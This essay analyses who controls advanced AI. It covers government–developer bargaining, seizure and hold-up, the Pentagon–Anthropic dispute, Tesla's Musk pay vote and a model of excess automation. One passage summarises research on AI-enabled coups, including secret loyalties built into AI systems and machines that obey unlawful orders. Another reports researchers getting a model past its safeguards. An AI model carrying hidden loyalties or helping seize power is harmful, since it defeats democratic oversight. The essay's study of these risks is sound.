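An outside option is what a party gets if the talks fail. Suppose a deal to supply the military is worth 100 to the government and the developer together. Without it, the government can buy a weaker system worth 30, and the developer can earn 40 from other customers. The deal adds 30 to the 70 they would have separately. In John Nash's standard solution, published in 1950, they split this gain equally, so the government gets 45 and the developer gets 55.

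Now suppose the government threatens to blacklist the developer if it refuses. This would cut the developer's outside option from 40 to 10 and the government's from 30 to 20. By the same rule, the government gets 55 and the developer 45. The threat works because it would hurt the developer more than the government. But it also has to be credible. If the developer refuses anyway, blacklisting it would only lower the government's payoff by 10, so the government needs some other reason to go through with it, such as the effect on other suppliers. And no threat will work on a developer that would rather lose the business than accept the terms.

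More capable AI systems could strengthen either the government or the developer. When several developers have similar systems, the government can replace one that refuses to cooperate. A developer far ahead of the others can demand more, but the government also has more to gain by seizing its system. Suppose a seizure would do the government 50 units of harm through lawsuits and disruption, and the system is worth 100 units with its staff but only 30 if they resign. The staff can then protect the company by threatening to resign, since the government would lose more than it gained. Once AI does most of the research, the system might be worth 90 units without them, so the government would gain from a seizure even if they resigned. However, a company with such a system might be better at hiding it, or the government might depend on it too heavily to risk a takeover.

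### The promise not to seize

Suppose that a system is worth 100 and costs 40 to develop, and that the government will seize it without payment with probability q. The developer invests only if

$$100(1-q)>40,$$

which means that q has to be below 60%. At 50%, the developer gains 10 on average. At 70%, it would lose 10, so it never starts. Economists call this a hold-up problem: one party has to spend money first, and the other can then take the proceeds.

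The government has good reason to promise not to seize the system, because it can collect 20 in tax from a successful developer but gets nothing if nobody invests. But once the system exists, the developer has already spent its 40, and the government can either collect 20 in tax or seize the system and take the whole 100. The developer can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe the promise. Rival states face the same commitment problem.

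A government that can close off a developer's other markets can also push it into a loss without taking it over. If the developer could get only 30 for the finished system elsewhere, it would accept any terms worth more than 30, even if they didn't cover the 40 it had already spent.

Compensation makes the promise easier to believe. If a government that seized the system had to repay the 40, the developer would at worst break even. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation for property it takes, but lost contracts and customers seldom count as property. Reputation also helps, because investors will avoid the next project if the government seizes this one. But the promise is least believable when the prize is largest, because a government that thinks this system will settle the contest permanently has little use for its reputation among investors.

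Fear of government seizure can slow development by keeping investors away. It can also speed development up, because a company that has already spent most of the money may hurry to get its system to customers before officials act.

### From contracts to nationalisation

Besides seizing AI, governments have options that would give them more control and options that would give them less. The main arrangements differ in who commands the systems and who can stop them.

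| Arrangement | Who commands the systems | Who can stop them | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The government, as owner | The government's leaders, or courts and the legislature if officials obey them | Ends the race between domestic companies, but may speed up the race with other states |
| State-led project | The government sets the goals and companies do the work | The government by cutting funds, or companies by withdrawing staff | Fast if the project pools chips and researchers to beat a rival |
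| Licensing | The developer | A regulator, by refusing or withdrawing a licence | Slower by the length of each review |
| Contracts | The customer, within terms the developer accepts | Either side for that customer's use, but not for other customers | Little change |

The main argument for public control is that a company ignores much of the harm it may do to outsiders, while an elected government answers to many of them. Voters did not choose the executives who decide how a country's army may use AI. A single public owner would also end the contest between domestic labs and have reason to choose the slow common pace that makes a catastrophe much less likely in Gan's model. But a government that nationalised its labs to beat another state would have much less reason to slow down.

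Licensing lets officials veto a system but doesn't give them command of it. If licenses are required only for releases, a developer could still use an unlicensed system for its own research.

### Obedient machines

Public control also carries a danger. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but machines could do the same work without refusing.

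Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real officers watch each other, so their refusals are not independent, but a coup that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that later users fail to detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that are especially good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Nationalisation makes the first and third routes easier for officials, because it puts the best systems under one chain of command. But company executives could use all three, so private control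 does not remove the danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train systems to refuse to help with a coup, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a law that would forbid certain government uses of AI unless Congress voted to make an exception for the specific system. More people would then have to agree before officials could deploy obedient machines. The law would not stop officials who were willing to ignore Congress, unless the machines refused unlawful orders.

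### The Pentagon and Anthropic

*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Common Dreams quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, threatening to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, Fortune (2026) reported.

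On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* says that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The threat therefore targeted Anthropic's other customers, much as the blacklisting did in the bargaining example.

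A few days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in California, noted that this would have treated the company as essential to national security. The proposal and the supply risk designation contradict each other as judgements about security, but they are consistent as bargaining threats because both worsen the consequences of refusing.

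Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company for criticising the government. When a threat has failed and carrying it out would hurt the government too, making a public example is one of the few things the government can gain by going ahead. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. The agreements don't show that any of these companies signed for fear of being treated like Anthropic.

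The Pentagon had also issued a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The company's good intentions did not change the result. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the dissenting judge said the law does not cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

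The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It neither forces Anthropic to supply a version without the restrictions nor bars the rest of the government from buying Claude. On 27 October, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on usage, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The president had told every agency to stop using Claude in February, so the government as a whole did not carry out its threat for long.

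Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gave way on the restrictions. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called the company a supply-chain risk on 20 November, in a CNBC interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both sides could hold out. The Pentagon had eight other suppliers, and a $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which had raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic says, though, that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

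Anthropic's refusal gave it less control over the machines than it might seem. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. And if another supplier accepts a use that Anthropic rejects, that supplier's machines will do the work instead.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on government access to new AI models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to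 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), mentions a period of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final period was 30 days, closer to what the industry wanted, and participation was voluntary. On paper, the government had yielded, and the administration explains in the order that it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But the government kept control of the test, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers who take part have little chance of contesting a designation based on classified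 results.

Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the researchers' finding and a phone call from Amazon's chief, Andy Jassy, apparently prompted the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

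The letter barred foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

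The Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the concessions Anthropic had made by then. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It had promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing cooperation. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on releases of future models.

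Anthropic yielded first and gave up more. It had refused the Pentagon for months, but each day of the suspension kept its newest products off the market while its rivals went on selling theirs. The delay hurt the government much less. Moving abroad would not have been easy, since an order against foreign access could also stop the company from taking its models with it.

The suspension may have done little for security. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including weaker ones from other developers, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. That is the company's own account, and the government has not published its evidence. But the suspension did give developers more reason to take later requests seriously. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved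 partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the usual process, and Sam Altman objected to the government "picking the customers". The June order had made early access voluntary, but a developer that declines now has to consider how else the government could restrict its release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to AI (printed in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, who had publicly defended the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

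The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and suggest better ways to respond under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Nobody has yielded to it so far, because the announcement gave it no power to license, seize or stop a system.

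The force could still give the government more power over developers. Civilian agencies partly weakened the Pentagon's attempt to isolate Anthropic by continuing to buy Claude, and a body that coordinated them could make the next threat harder to ignore. Davidson and colleagues' argument applies to the force for the same reason. Its four leaders all work for the executive branch, and Congress and the courts are not represented. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A force that aims to be first is more likely to seek a say in who gets new systems than to ask developers to slow down.

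## The Tesla vote and control of a robot fleet

Even if a company keeps the government at a distance, its executives and shareholders still have to settle who controls its machines. Shareholders of Tesla, the electric car company run by Elon Musk, voted on something close to this question in November 2025, when the company was developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Fore (2025), in *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*, reports that Musk told investors the month before that he would not feel comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". He wanted "not current control, but a strong influence" over the robots, and thought that a voting share of about 25 per cent would give him this while still letting shareholders fire him if he went "insane".

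### The plan and the vote

Tesla's board proposed to grant Musk 423.7 million shares, about 12% of the company, in 12 equal parts that he would have to earn, according to the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). He already held about 13%. Jacobs (2025), in *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*, puts his stake at 25% if he earns all 12 parts, while Fore puts it at nearly 29%. The higher figure probably counts shares from a 2018 award that was then disputed in court.

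To earn each part, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet operational targets. Tesla was worth about $1.54 trillion at the time. The targets Jacobs lists include yearly profits of up to $400 billion, a million robotaxis in service and a million Optimus robots. None of them concerns safety or what the robots may do. Musk therefore gains votes, and with them control of the fleet, partly by deploying robots quickly.

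Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, said that Musk cared more about the votes than the money. In an interview reproduced in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), she said the board would have given him the votes alone if it could. But she explained that a company can create shares with extra votes only before it first sells stock to the public. Under the plan, Musk can instead vote the shares as soon as he earns them, but he gets their economic value after seven and a half years at the earliest.

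Glass Lewis (2025), one of the two main firms that advise investors how to vote, opposed the award as "excessively dilutive", meaning that it would shrink other shareholders' stakes too much. The other firm, ISS, called the award's size "astronomical", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Elon Musk Warns He May Leave Tesla* (2025). A coalition of unions and watchdog groups argued that Musk's politics had damaged the brand. Critics also doubted that the board had bargained hard, since its members' unusually high pay made it difficult for them to stand up to Musk.

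On 6 November, roughly 75% of the voting shares backed the plan, which the board supported. But at the same meeting, 54% of the votes cast went to a proposal the board had opposed, to elect all the directors every year.

### Was the threat credible?

Musk had posted in early 2024 that without about 25% of the votes he would "prefer to build products outside of Tesla". But leaving would have been expensive. His 13% of Tesla was worth about $200 billion, so he would have lost about $100 billion if the share price had halved when he left. Tesla also owned the Optimus designs, so he would have had to start again without them. After the post, he had kept developing the robot at Tesla for well over a year without the 25%.

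But Musk could have carried out a milder version of the threat without resigning. He had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and could have started new projects there while keeping his job and his shares at Tesla. He would have given up much less that way, so this threat was easier to believe.

Shareholders didn't need to be sure that he would go. Suppose Tesla is worth 100 with Musk and v without him, the award costs the other shareholders 12, and he leaves with probability q if they reject it. They do better by approving when

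$$88 > 100(1-q)+vq.$$

A television interviewer asked Denholm whether Tesla would be worth half as much without Musk. She said it was hard to tell but there was "definitely a premium". If Tesla would lose half its value without him, shareholders should approve the award once they think the chance of his leaving is above 24%. If it would lose 20%, the threshold is 60%. Two investors who found the threat equally believable could therefore vote differently because they disagreed about how much Musk was worth to Tesla. The example overstates the cost of the award, which pays nothing if Tesla misses its targets, and leaves out any extra effort it might draw from him.

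The shareholders' best alternative may have been a smaller award, but the ballot offered only this one or none, which helped Musk. If v is 50 and he is as likely to leave as to stay, rejection is worth 75 to shareholders on average. They would therefore accept an award that cost them up to 25, even if one that cost 5 would have been enough to keep him. In her letter to shareholders, Denholm made rejection look even riskier by warning that Musk might give up his position. This doesn't prove that the threat decided the vote, since some investors may have liked a plan that pays only for growth.

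### A year later

By October 2026, Musk had not earned any of the 12 parts, according to Reuters' *Tesla asks shareholders to re-elect Musk, Denholm and Straubel*. Until he earns them, Tesla's corporate secretary votes those shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, so they add nothing to his influence. Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* reports that his stake had still risen to 19.8%. The Delaware Supreme Court had reinstated his 2018 award, and he exercised its options in June. He was still building robots at Tesla with less than the 25% he had asked for, though he could still earn more.

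The robot army was also some way off. In October, Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, and Musk set a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). At that rate, Tesla would make a million in less than a year. But the company has not said how many it has built, and iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* notes that Tesla still has to improve the hands and the robot's handling of tasks without a fixed sequence of steps. Musk has a poor record of meeting his timetables. At the December 2026 meeting, he said that Tesla's software was "very close" to letting drivers sleep during the trip, much as he had promised a year before.

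Shareholders re-elected Musk to the board at that meeting. By then Tesla was discussing a merger with his rocket company SpaceX. *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that Musk has voting control at SpaceX. If he kept that control in the merged company, he would have more than a strong influence over the robots, even if he earned none of the award. The companies have not agreed terms, and holders of half of all Tesla's shares would have to vote for a merger. Musk says he has stayed out of the talks, but SpaceX says a deal would need his approval.

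### What the owner decides

Economists use the term "residual control right" for the power to decide whatever contracts leave open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on this right in 1986. They reasoned that no contract can cover every situation, so the owner of the asset decides the rest.

Suppose a warehouse rents 1,000 robots from Tesla for three years to move boxes, and the contract doesn't cover whether the robots may guard the gates during a strike. Tesla owns the robots, so it can refuse or charge extra. If the warehouse had bought them outright, it could decide for itself, within the law. On the day of the vote, Musk suggested that a robot could follow a convicted criminal around to prevent further crimes, in place of prison, according to RenewEconomy's *Elon Musk gets his trillion dollar payday*. His pay plan doesn't settle whether Tesla should offer such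 a service, so the board and the executives it appoints would decide, unless a government stepped in.

Tesla's shareholders do not own its robots, and even someone with a quarter of the shares cannot give orders to a single machine. Musk directs the robot programme because he is chief executive, and his votes mainly make it harder to remove him from that job. He wanted the votes before building the fleet because shareholders could otherwise dismiss him after he built it, and he would lose control of it. This is a hold-up problem like that of a developer who fears that the government will seize its system.

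### How much power a quarter of the votes gives

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in 1954. In their model, shareholders back a proposal one at a time, in random order. A shareholder's power is the chance of being the deciding voter, whose shares take the total past half.

Take one holder with a share w of the votes, below one half, and a vast number of tiny holders with the rest. The large holder decides the vote by arriving when the others have between ½ − w and ½ of all the votes. That range has width w, and the tiny holders' total runs from 0 to 1 − w, so the large holder's power is

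$$\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For example, a large holder with 25% of the votes decides the outcome if it arrives after between 25 and 50 of the others' 75 percentage points have arrived, which happens one time in three. The last column of the table gives a simpler measure, the proportion of the other votes that opponents need to win if everyone votes.

| Large holder's share | Chance of deciding the vote | Other votes needed to win against it |
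|---|---|---|
| 13% | 15% | 57% |
| 19.8% | 25% | 62% |
| 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 29% | 41% | 70% |

Increasing the stake from 13% to 25% thus more than doubles the large holder's power, but a determined majority of the other shareholders can still outvote the holder. This fits what Musk said he wanted.

The table is illustrative and does not measure Musk's real power. It assumes that nobody else holds a large block, but the fund manager Vanguard has 5.3%. It also treats the tiny holders as independent, although many funds follow the same advisers and some private investors admire Musk. If holders of another 10% always voted with him, together they would form a block of 30%, which has a 43% chance of deciding the vote. Tesla is introducing standing instructions that let private investors vote with the board automatically at later meetings. These could create such a block whenever the board sides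 with Musk, though investors can override them or choose a version that excludes mergers and contested elections.

UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* reports that only three of Tesla's nine directors come up for election each year, so opponents would need at least two annual meetings to replace a majority. To change the governing documents, they need the votes of two thirds of all outstanding shares, so shares that aren't voted count against a change. A holder with 25% could block a change if owners of a little over 8% more opposed it or didn't vote.

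### Shares, software and legal responsibility

Voting power matters only if the robots obey whoever the voters put in charge. Commanding a fleet requires access to the software that directs it, and an engineer who can approve updates may have that access without owning any shares. If the software kept accepting Musk's orders after shareholders voted him out, they still would not control the robots. This would be a corporate version of the hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues warn about in "AI-Enabled Coups".

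Buying a robot does not guarantee control of it either. If Tesla can change how an Optimus behaves with a software update, the company keeps much of the control after the sale. Musk has described a similar arrangement for the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel. Owners might one day add theirs to an autonomous fleet, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). The fleet's software would then decide where the customer's car went.

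Legal responsibility is a separate matter. If a robot injures someone, courts will usually look to the manufacturer for a defect and to the owner or operator for careless use. Shareholders ordinarily risk only what their shares are worth, so a large shareholder may push for a dangerous use of the fleet and bear only part of the loss if it goes wrong, which is an externality. Harvard Magazine's *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* reports that in 2016 the American road safety agency said it would treat the software as being in control of a self-driving vehicle. But software cannot pay damages, so a company or a person still has to.

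### Freeman's case for owning the robots

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman is more concerned with who gets the income from the machines. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn what they earn. If they own the robot, they keep their income and no longer have to work. If somebody else owns it, they have to look for new work at lower pay while the owner collects their old earnings. The robot's effect on workers therefore depends on who owns it. Freeman expects people to go on finding work where machines have the smallest advantage, but that work won't necessarily pay well.

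He proposes that workers own a large part of the capital that replaces them, through employee share schemes, profit-sharing, pension funds or their own investments. Governments could encourage this with tax breaks or by favouring firms that offer such schemes when they buy goods. He has less hope for trade unions, which have grown weaker, or for redistribution through taxes, which governments with tight budgets may not attempt.

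The median Tesla employee earned $62,786 in 2025, according to a union federation's figures reported in Mint. At a 5% annual return, an employee would need about $1.26 million in shares to replace that wage. Most workers could not save that much before a robot took their job, so somebody would have to give them the shares or lend them money to buy shares.

Even workers who received enough shares to live on the dividends would not control the robots, because each small holder's vote would almost never decide anything. Workers who own shares through a pension fund usually leave the voting to its managers. They could gain influence by voting as a block, but they would have to organise first, whereas Musk already holds his votes himself. In the Harvard Magazine essay, Freeman also suggests changing how companies are run so that workers have more say over the introduction of new technology, which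 would give them some control even without shares. For instance, an elected employee council with the right to delay a new line of robots could affect both when the robots arrived and who profited from them.

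## Why firms may replace workers sooner than suits them

Competition may push owners to replace workers with machines before it is in their own interest. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a firm 30 a year. The worker is also a customer, and without a wage spends 50 less on what the firm and any competitors sell. A firm with no competitors would lose the whole 50, so it keeps the worker. If ten firms share the market equally, a firm that replaces a worker loses only 5 in sales and gains 25 overall, so each of the ten does it. When each replaces one worker, total sales fall by 500, or 50 per firm. Each firm saves only 30, so all ten are worse off.

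The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this problem in "The AI Layoff Trap" (March 2026). The lost demand is an externality, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With two firms, one that automates alone gains 5 and the other loses 25. If both automate, each loses 20. Automating therefore leaves a firm 5 better off than holding back, whatever the other firm does. Even executives who understand the problem perfectly will automate, and they will break a promise to hold back unless somebody enforces it.

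### How far firms go, and how early

In the model, N identical firms each have the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and a machine does it for c, so a machine saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η (eta) of their old pay from new jobs or benefits. Each replaced worker therefore reduces the industry's sales by

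$$\ell=\lambda(1-\eta)w.$$

The opening example fits a wage of 100, a machine that costs 70, workers who spend half their income on the industry's products, and no new income for those who lose their jobs.

Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. The cost of switching the next task to a machine rises steadily from 0 for the easiest to k for the hardest. A firm goes on automating until that cost equals the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. If all the firms decided together, they would subtract the whole loss. The shares of tasks they automate in equilibrium (NE) and in cooperation (CO) are

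$$\alpha^{NE}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha^{CO}=\frac{s-\ell}{k},$$

or 0 or 1 if a formula goes outside that range. The gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Suppose the machine now costs 40, so that it saves 60, and k is 100. The last column compares each firm's profit per original job with what that profit would be if nobody automated.

| Firms | Tasks automated | Best for the firms together | Change in profit |
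|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | +0.5 |
| 2 | 35% | 10% | −2.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | −7.5 |
| 10 | 55% | 10% | −9.6 |
| 100 | 59.5% | 10% | −11.8 |

Adding a second firm causes half of the largest increase in the automation rate that competition can cause. The 10% rate maximizes the owners' joint profit, without counting workers' lost pay. If that lost pay counted as much as profits, the best rate in this example would be zero.

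The model has only one period, but it can show how much too soon firms begin to automate. Suppose that a machine costs 100 at first, the same as a worker, and gets 10% cheaper each year. Each of ten firms, deciding alone, begins to automate once the saving exceeds 5, which takes about six months. If they decided jointly, they would wait until it exceeded 50, which takes about six and a half years.

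If better AI only makes machines cheaper, both rates rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. The gap widens if a machine gets more done than the worker it replaces, because a firm that automates more than its rivals can then produce more and take some of their sales. When all the firms do this, no firm's share changes. If each worker's output sells for 150 before any automation and a machine produces 20% more per task, ten firms automate about 73% of tasks instead of 55%, while the best joint rate stays at 10%.

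Falling wages would make workers less tempting to replace, but firms could still automate too much. If the wage dropped from 100 to 80, the ten firms would automate 36% of tasks, while the best rate for them as a group would drop to zero. If wages fell until machines saved nothing, automation would stop, but the remaining workers would then earn little more than the machines cost.

### Changing the decision to automate

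Falk and Tsoukalas test several remedies. Most fail because they change how much money firms or workers have without changing what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. The table applies their formulas to the ten firms in the example.

| Remedy | Tasks automated | Best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 10% |
| Universal basic income | 55% | 10% |
| Tax on profits | 55% | 10% |
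| Workers receive half of all profits | 54% | 10% |
| Workers receive all profits | 51% | 10% |
| Displaced workers recover half their pay | 57.5% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 35% in those five, 55% in the rest | 10% |
| Tax of 45 per automated task | 10% | 10% |

A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not they have lost their job. It supports sales and living standards, but a firm that replaces a worker still saves 60 and loses 5. A basic income could make matters worse if higher profits attracted more firms to the industry. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

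Giving workers shares, which Freeman proposed as a source of income for them, also helps a little here because workers spend part of the profits on the industry's products. Firms would not do it voluntarily, because if one of the ten firms gives its workers 1 unit of profit, they spend 0.50 on the industry's products and only 0.05 returns to that firm.

Retraining slightly raises the amount of automation firms choose, but it raises the best amount much more, because a displaced worker who finds a good job goes on spending. If displaced workers recovered all their old pay, the gap between the two amounts would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, since each would capture only a tenth of the extra spending it created. Falk and Tsoukalas still list retraining, in one version of their abstract, among the measures that cannot eliminate excess automation,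 because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

Bargaining fails both within a firm and among firms. A firm's own workers can demand severance pay, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, whose owners take no part in the negotiation. An agreement among all ten firms would cover the whole loss, but each would gain by breaking it, and none can easily see how much the others have automated. Repetition helps less than in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because firms can't easily undo automation once they have paid for it.

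A tax on each automated task changes a firm's decision to automate. Each of the ten firms already bears 5 of the 50 in lost sales, so a tax of 45 makes it take the rest into account. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. In the example, firms would be better off with the tax even if the government kept the money. Their profit per original job would be 4 below its level without automation, rather than the 9.6 below it would be with no tax. If the government returned the money to all firms equally, profit would be 0.5 above that level. If the money went to retraining instead and displaced workers eventually recovered half their pay, the right tax would fall to 22.5.

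A law requiring severance pay for every replaced worker would have much the same effect as this tax, with the money going directly to the worker. Severance therefore fails in the model mainly when workers have to bargain for it.

The right tax is hard to set. If machines produce 20% more than workers, the tax has to rise from 45 to about 71 to cancel the incentive to take rivals' sales. Officials also have to know how many tasks a firm has automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing audits and compulsory reports. Those could show that an old firm had replaced its call centre staff, but a new firm that never hired anyone has no replaced workers to count. If the tax missed such firms, they could undercut those that paid it.

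Foreign firms raise the same difficulty. With the tax, a domestic firm pays 85 per task for a machine, while a foreign rival pays 40. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a country acting alone could push automation abroad, and they suggest international coordination or an import charge like those used in carbon policy. For an import charge, customs officers would need to estimate how much of an imported product was made by machines. The tax is easier to defend for services that customers must buy locally than for software, which firms can sell from anywhere.

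### Does the spending really disappear?

This is a trap because of the lost sales, so the outcome depends heavily on where the replaced worker's wage goes. When a machine that costs 40 replaces a worker who earned 100, the firm's owners get 60 and the machine's supplier gets 40. If both spent half their share on the industry's products, as the worker did, sales would not fall.

In the basic model, neither the owners nor the AI supplier spends anything on the industry's products. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend half their profits on them, and the ten firms then automate 51% of tasks, still far above the best rate of 10%. But in their equations the supplier still spends none of its 40 on these products. This is reasonable for a town or a small country that buys its AI from elsewhere, but less so for the world economy, where the supplier's engineers, builders and shareholders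 are customers too.

Mike (2026), in *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, also objects to the assumptions of a single closed industry, identical firms and owners who spend nothing, though he writes as a reviewer of AI papers and says he is no expert in economics. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. But owners can also spend the money saved in other industries or invest it there, for example in data centres. Total demand falls only if some of the money is neither spent nor invested. That could happen, since rich people tend to save more of their income than workers do, but the amount is an empirical question that can't be resolved with the model.

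In the basic model, a machine produces exactly what the worker did and firms sell everything they make, so lower demand reduces prices. The ten firms supply as much as before. People who still have an income can buy more with it, while those who lost their jobs can buy less. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this when they say that a measure based on money understates the gain in consumption if machines produce more than workers. In the example with more productive machines, output rises by about 15%. The claim that everybody loses therefore applies to wages and profits measured in money, and it is weaker when applied to what people can buy.

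Other critics accept that firms may replace workers sooner than suits them, but disagree with the proposed remedy. The writer John Ganz, in Unpopular Front, recognises in this Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms to harm the system they depend on, and John Maynard Keynes's point that the wages one firm pays become another firm's sales. Ganz finds a tax too mild and wants society to coordinate investment. In the model, a single decision-maker for all firms would choose the rate of automation that is best for profits. But it would also be a monopoly that controlled all the machines and could raise prices, a power the model leaves out.

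According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas says the work is neither a prediction that AI will crash the economy nor an argument against AI. He wants the debate to cover the incentive to automate as well as help for people after automation. HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* adds that the economists think job losses so far are too small for anyone to detect the effect.

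### Young workers and the first layoffs

If firms were already in the trap, their profits should fall while they lay off large numbers of people, especially in industries with many competitors and capable AI. Ordinary models of competition do not predict that a cost-cutting technology will reduce profits. Falk and Tsoukalas would look for this pattern first in customer support, software services and bank back offices.

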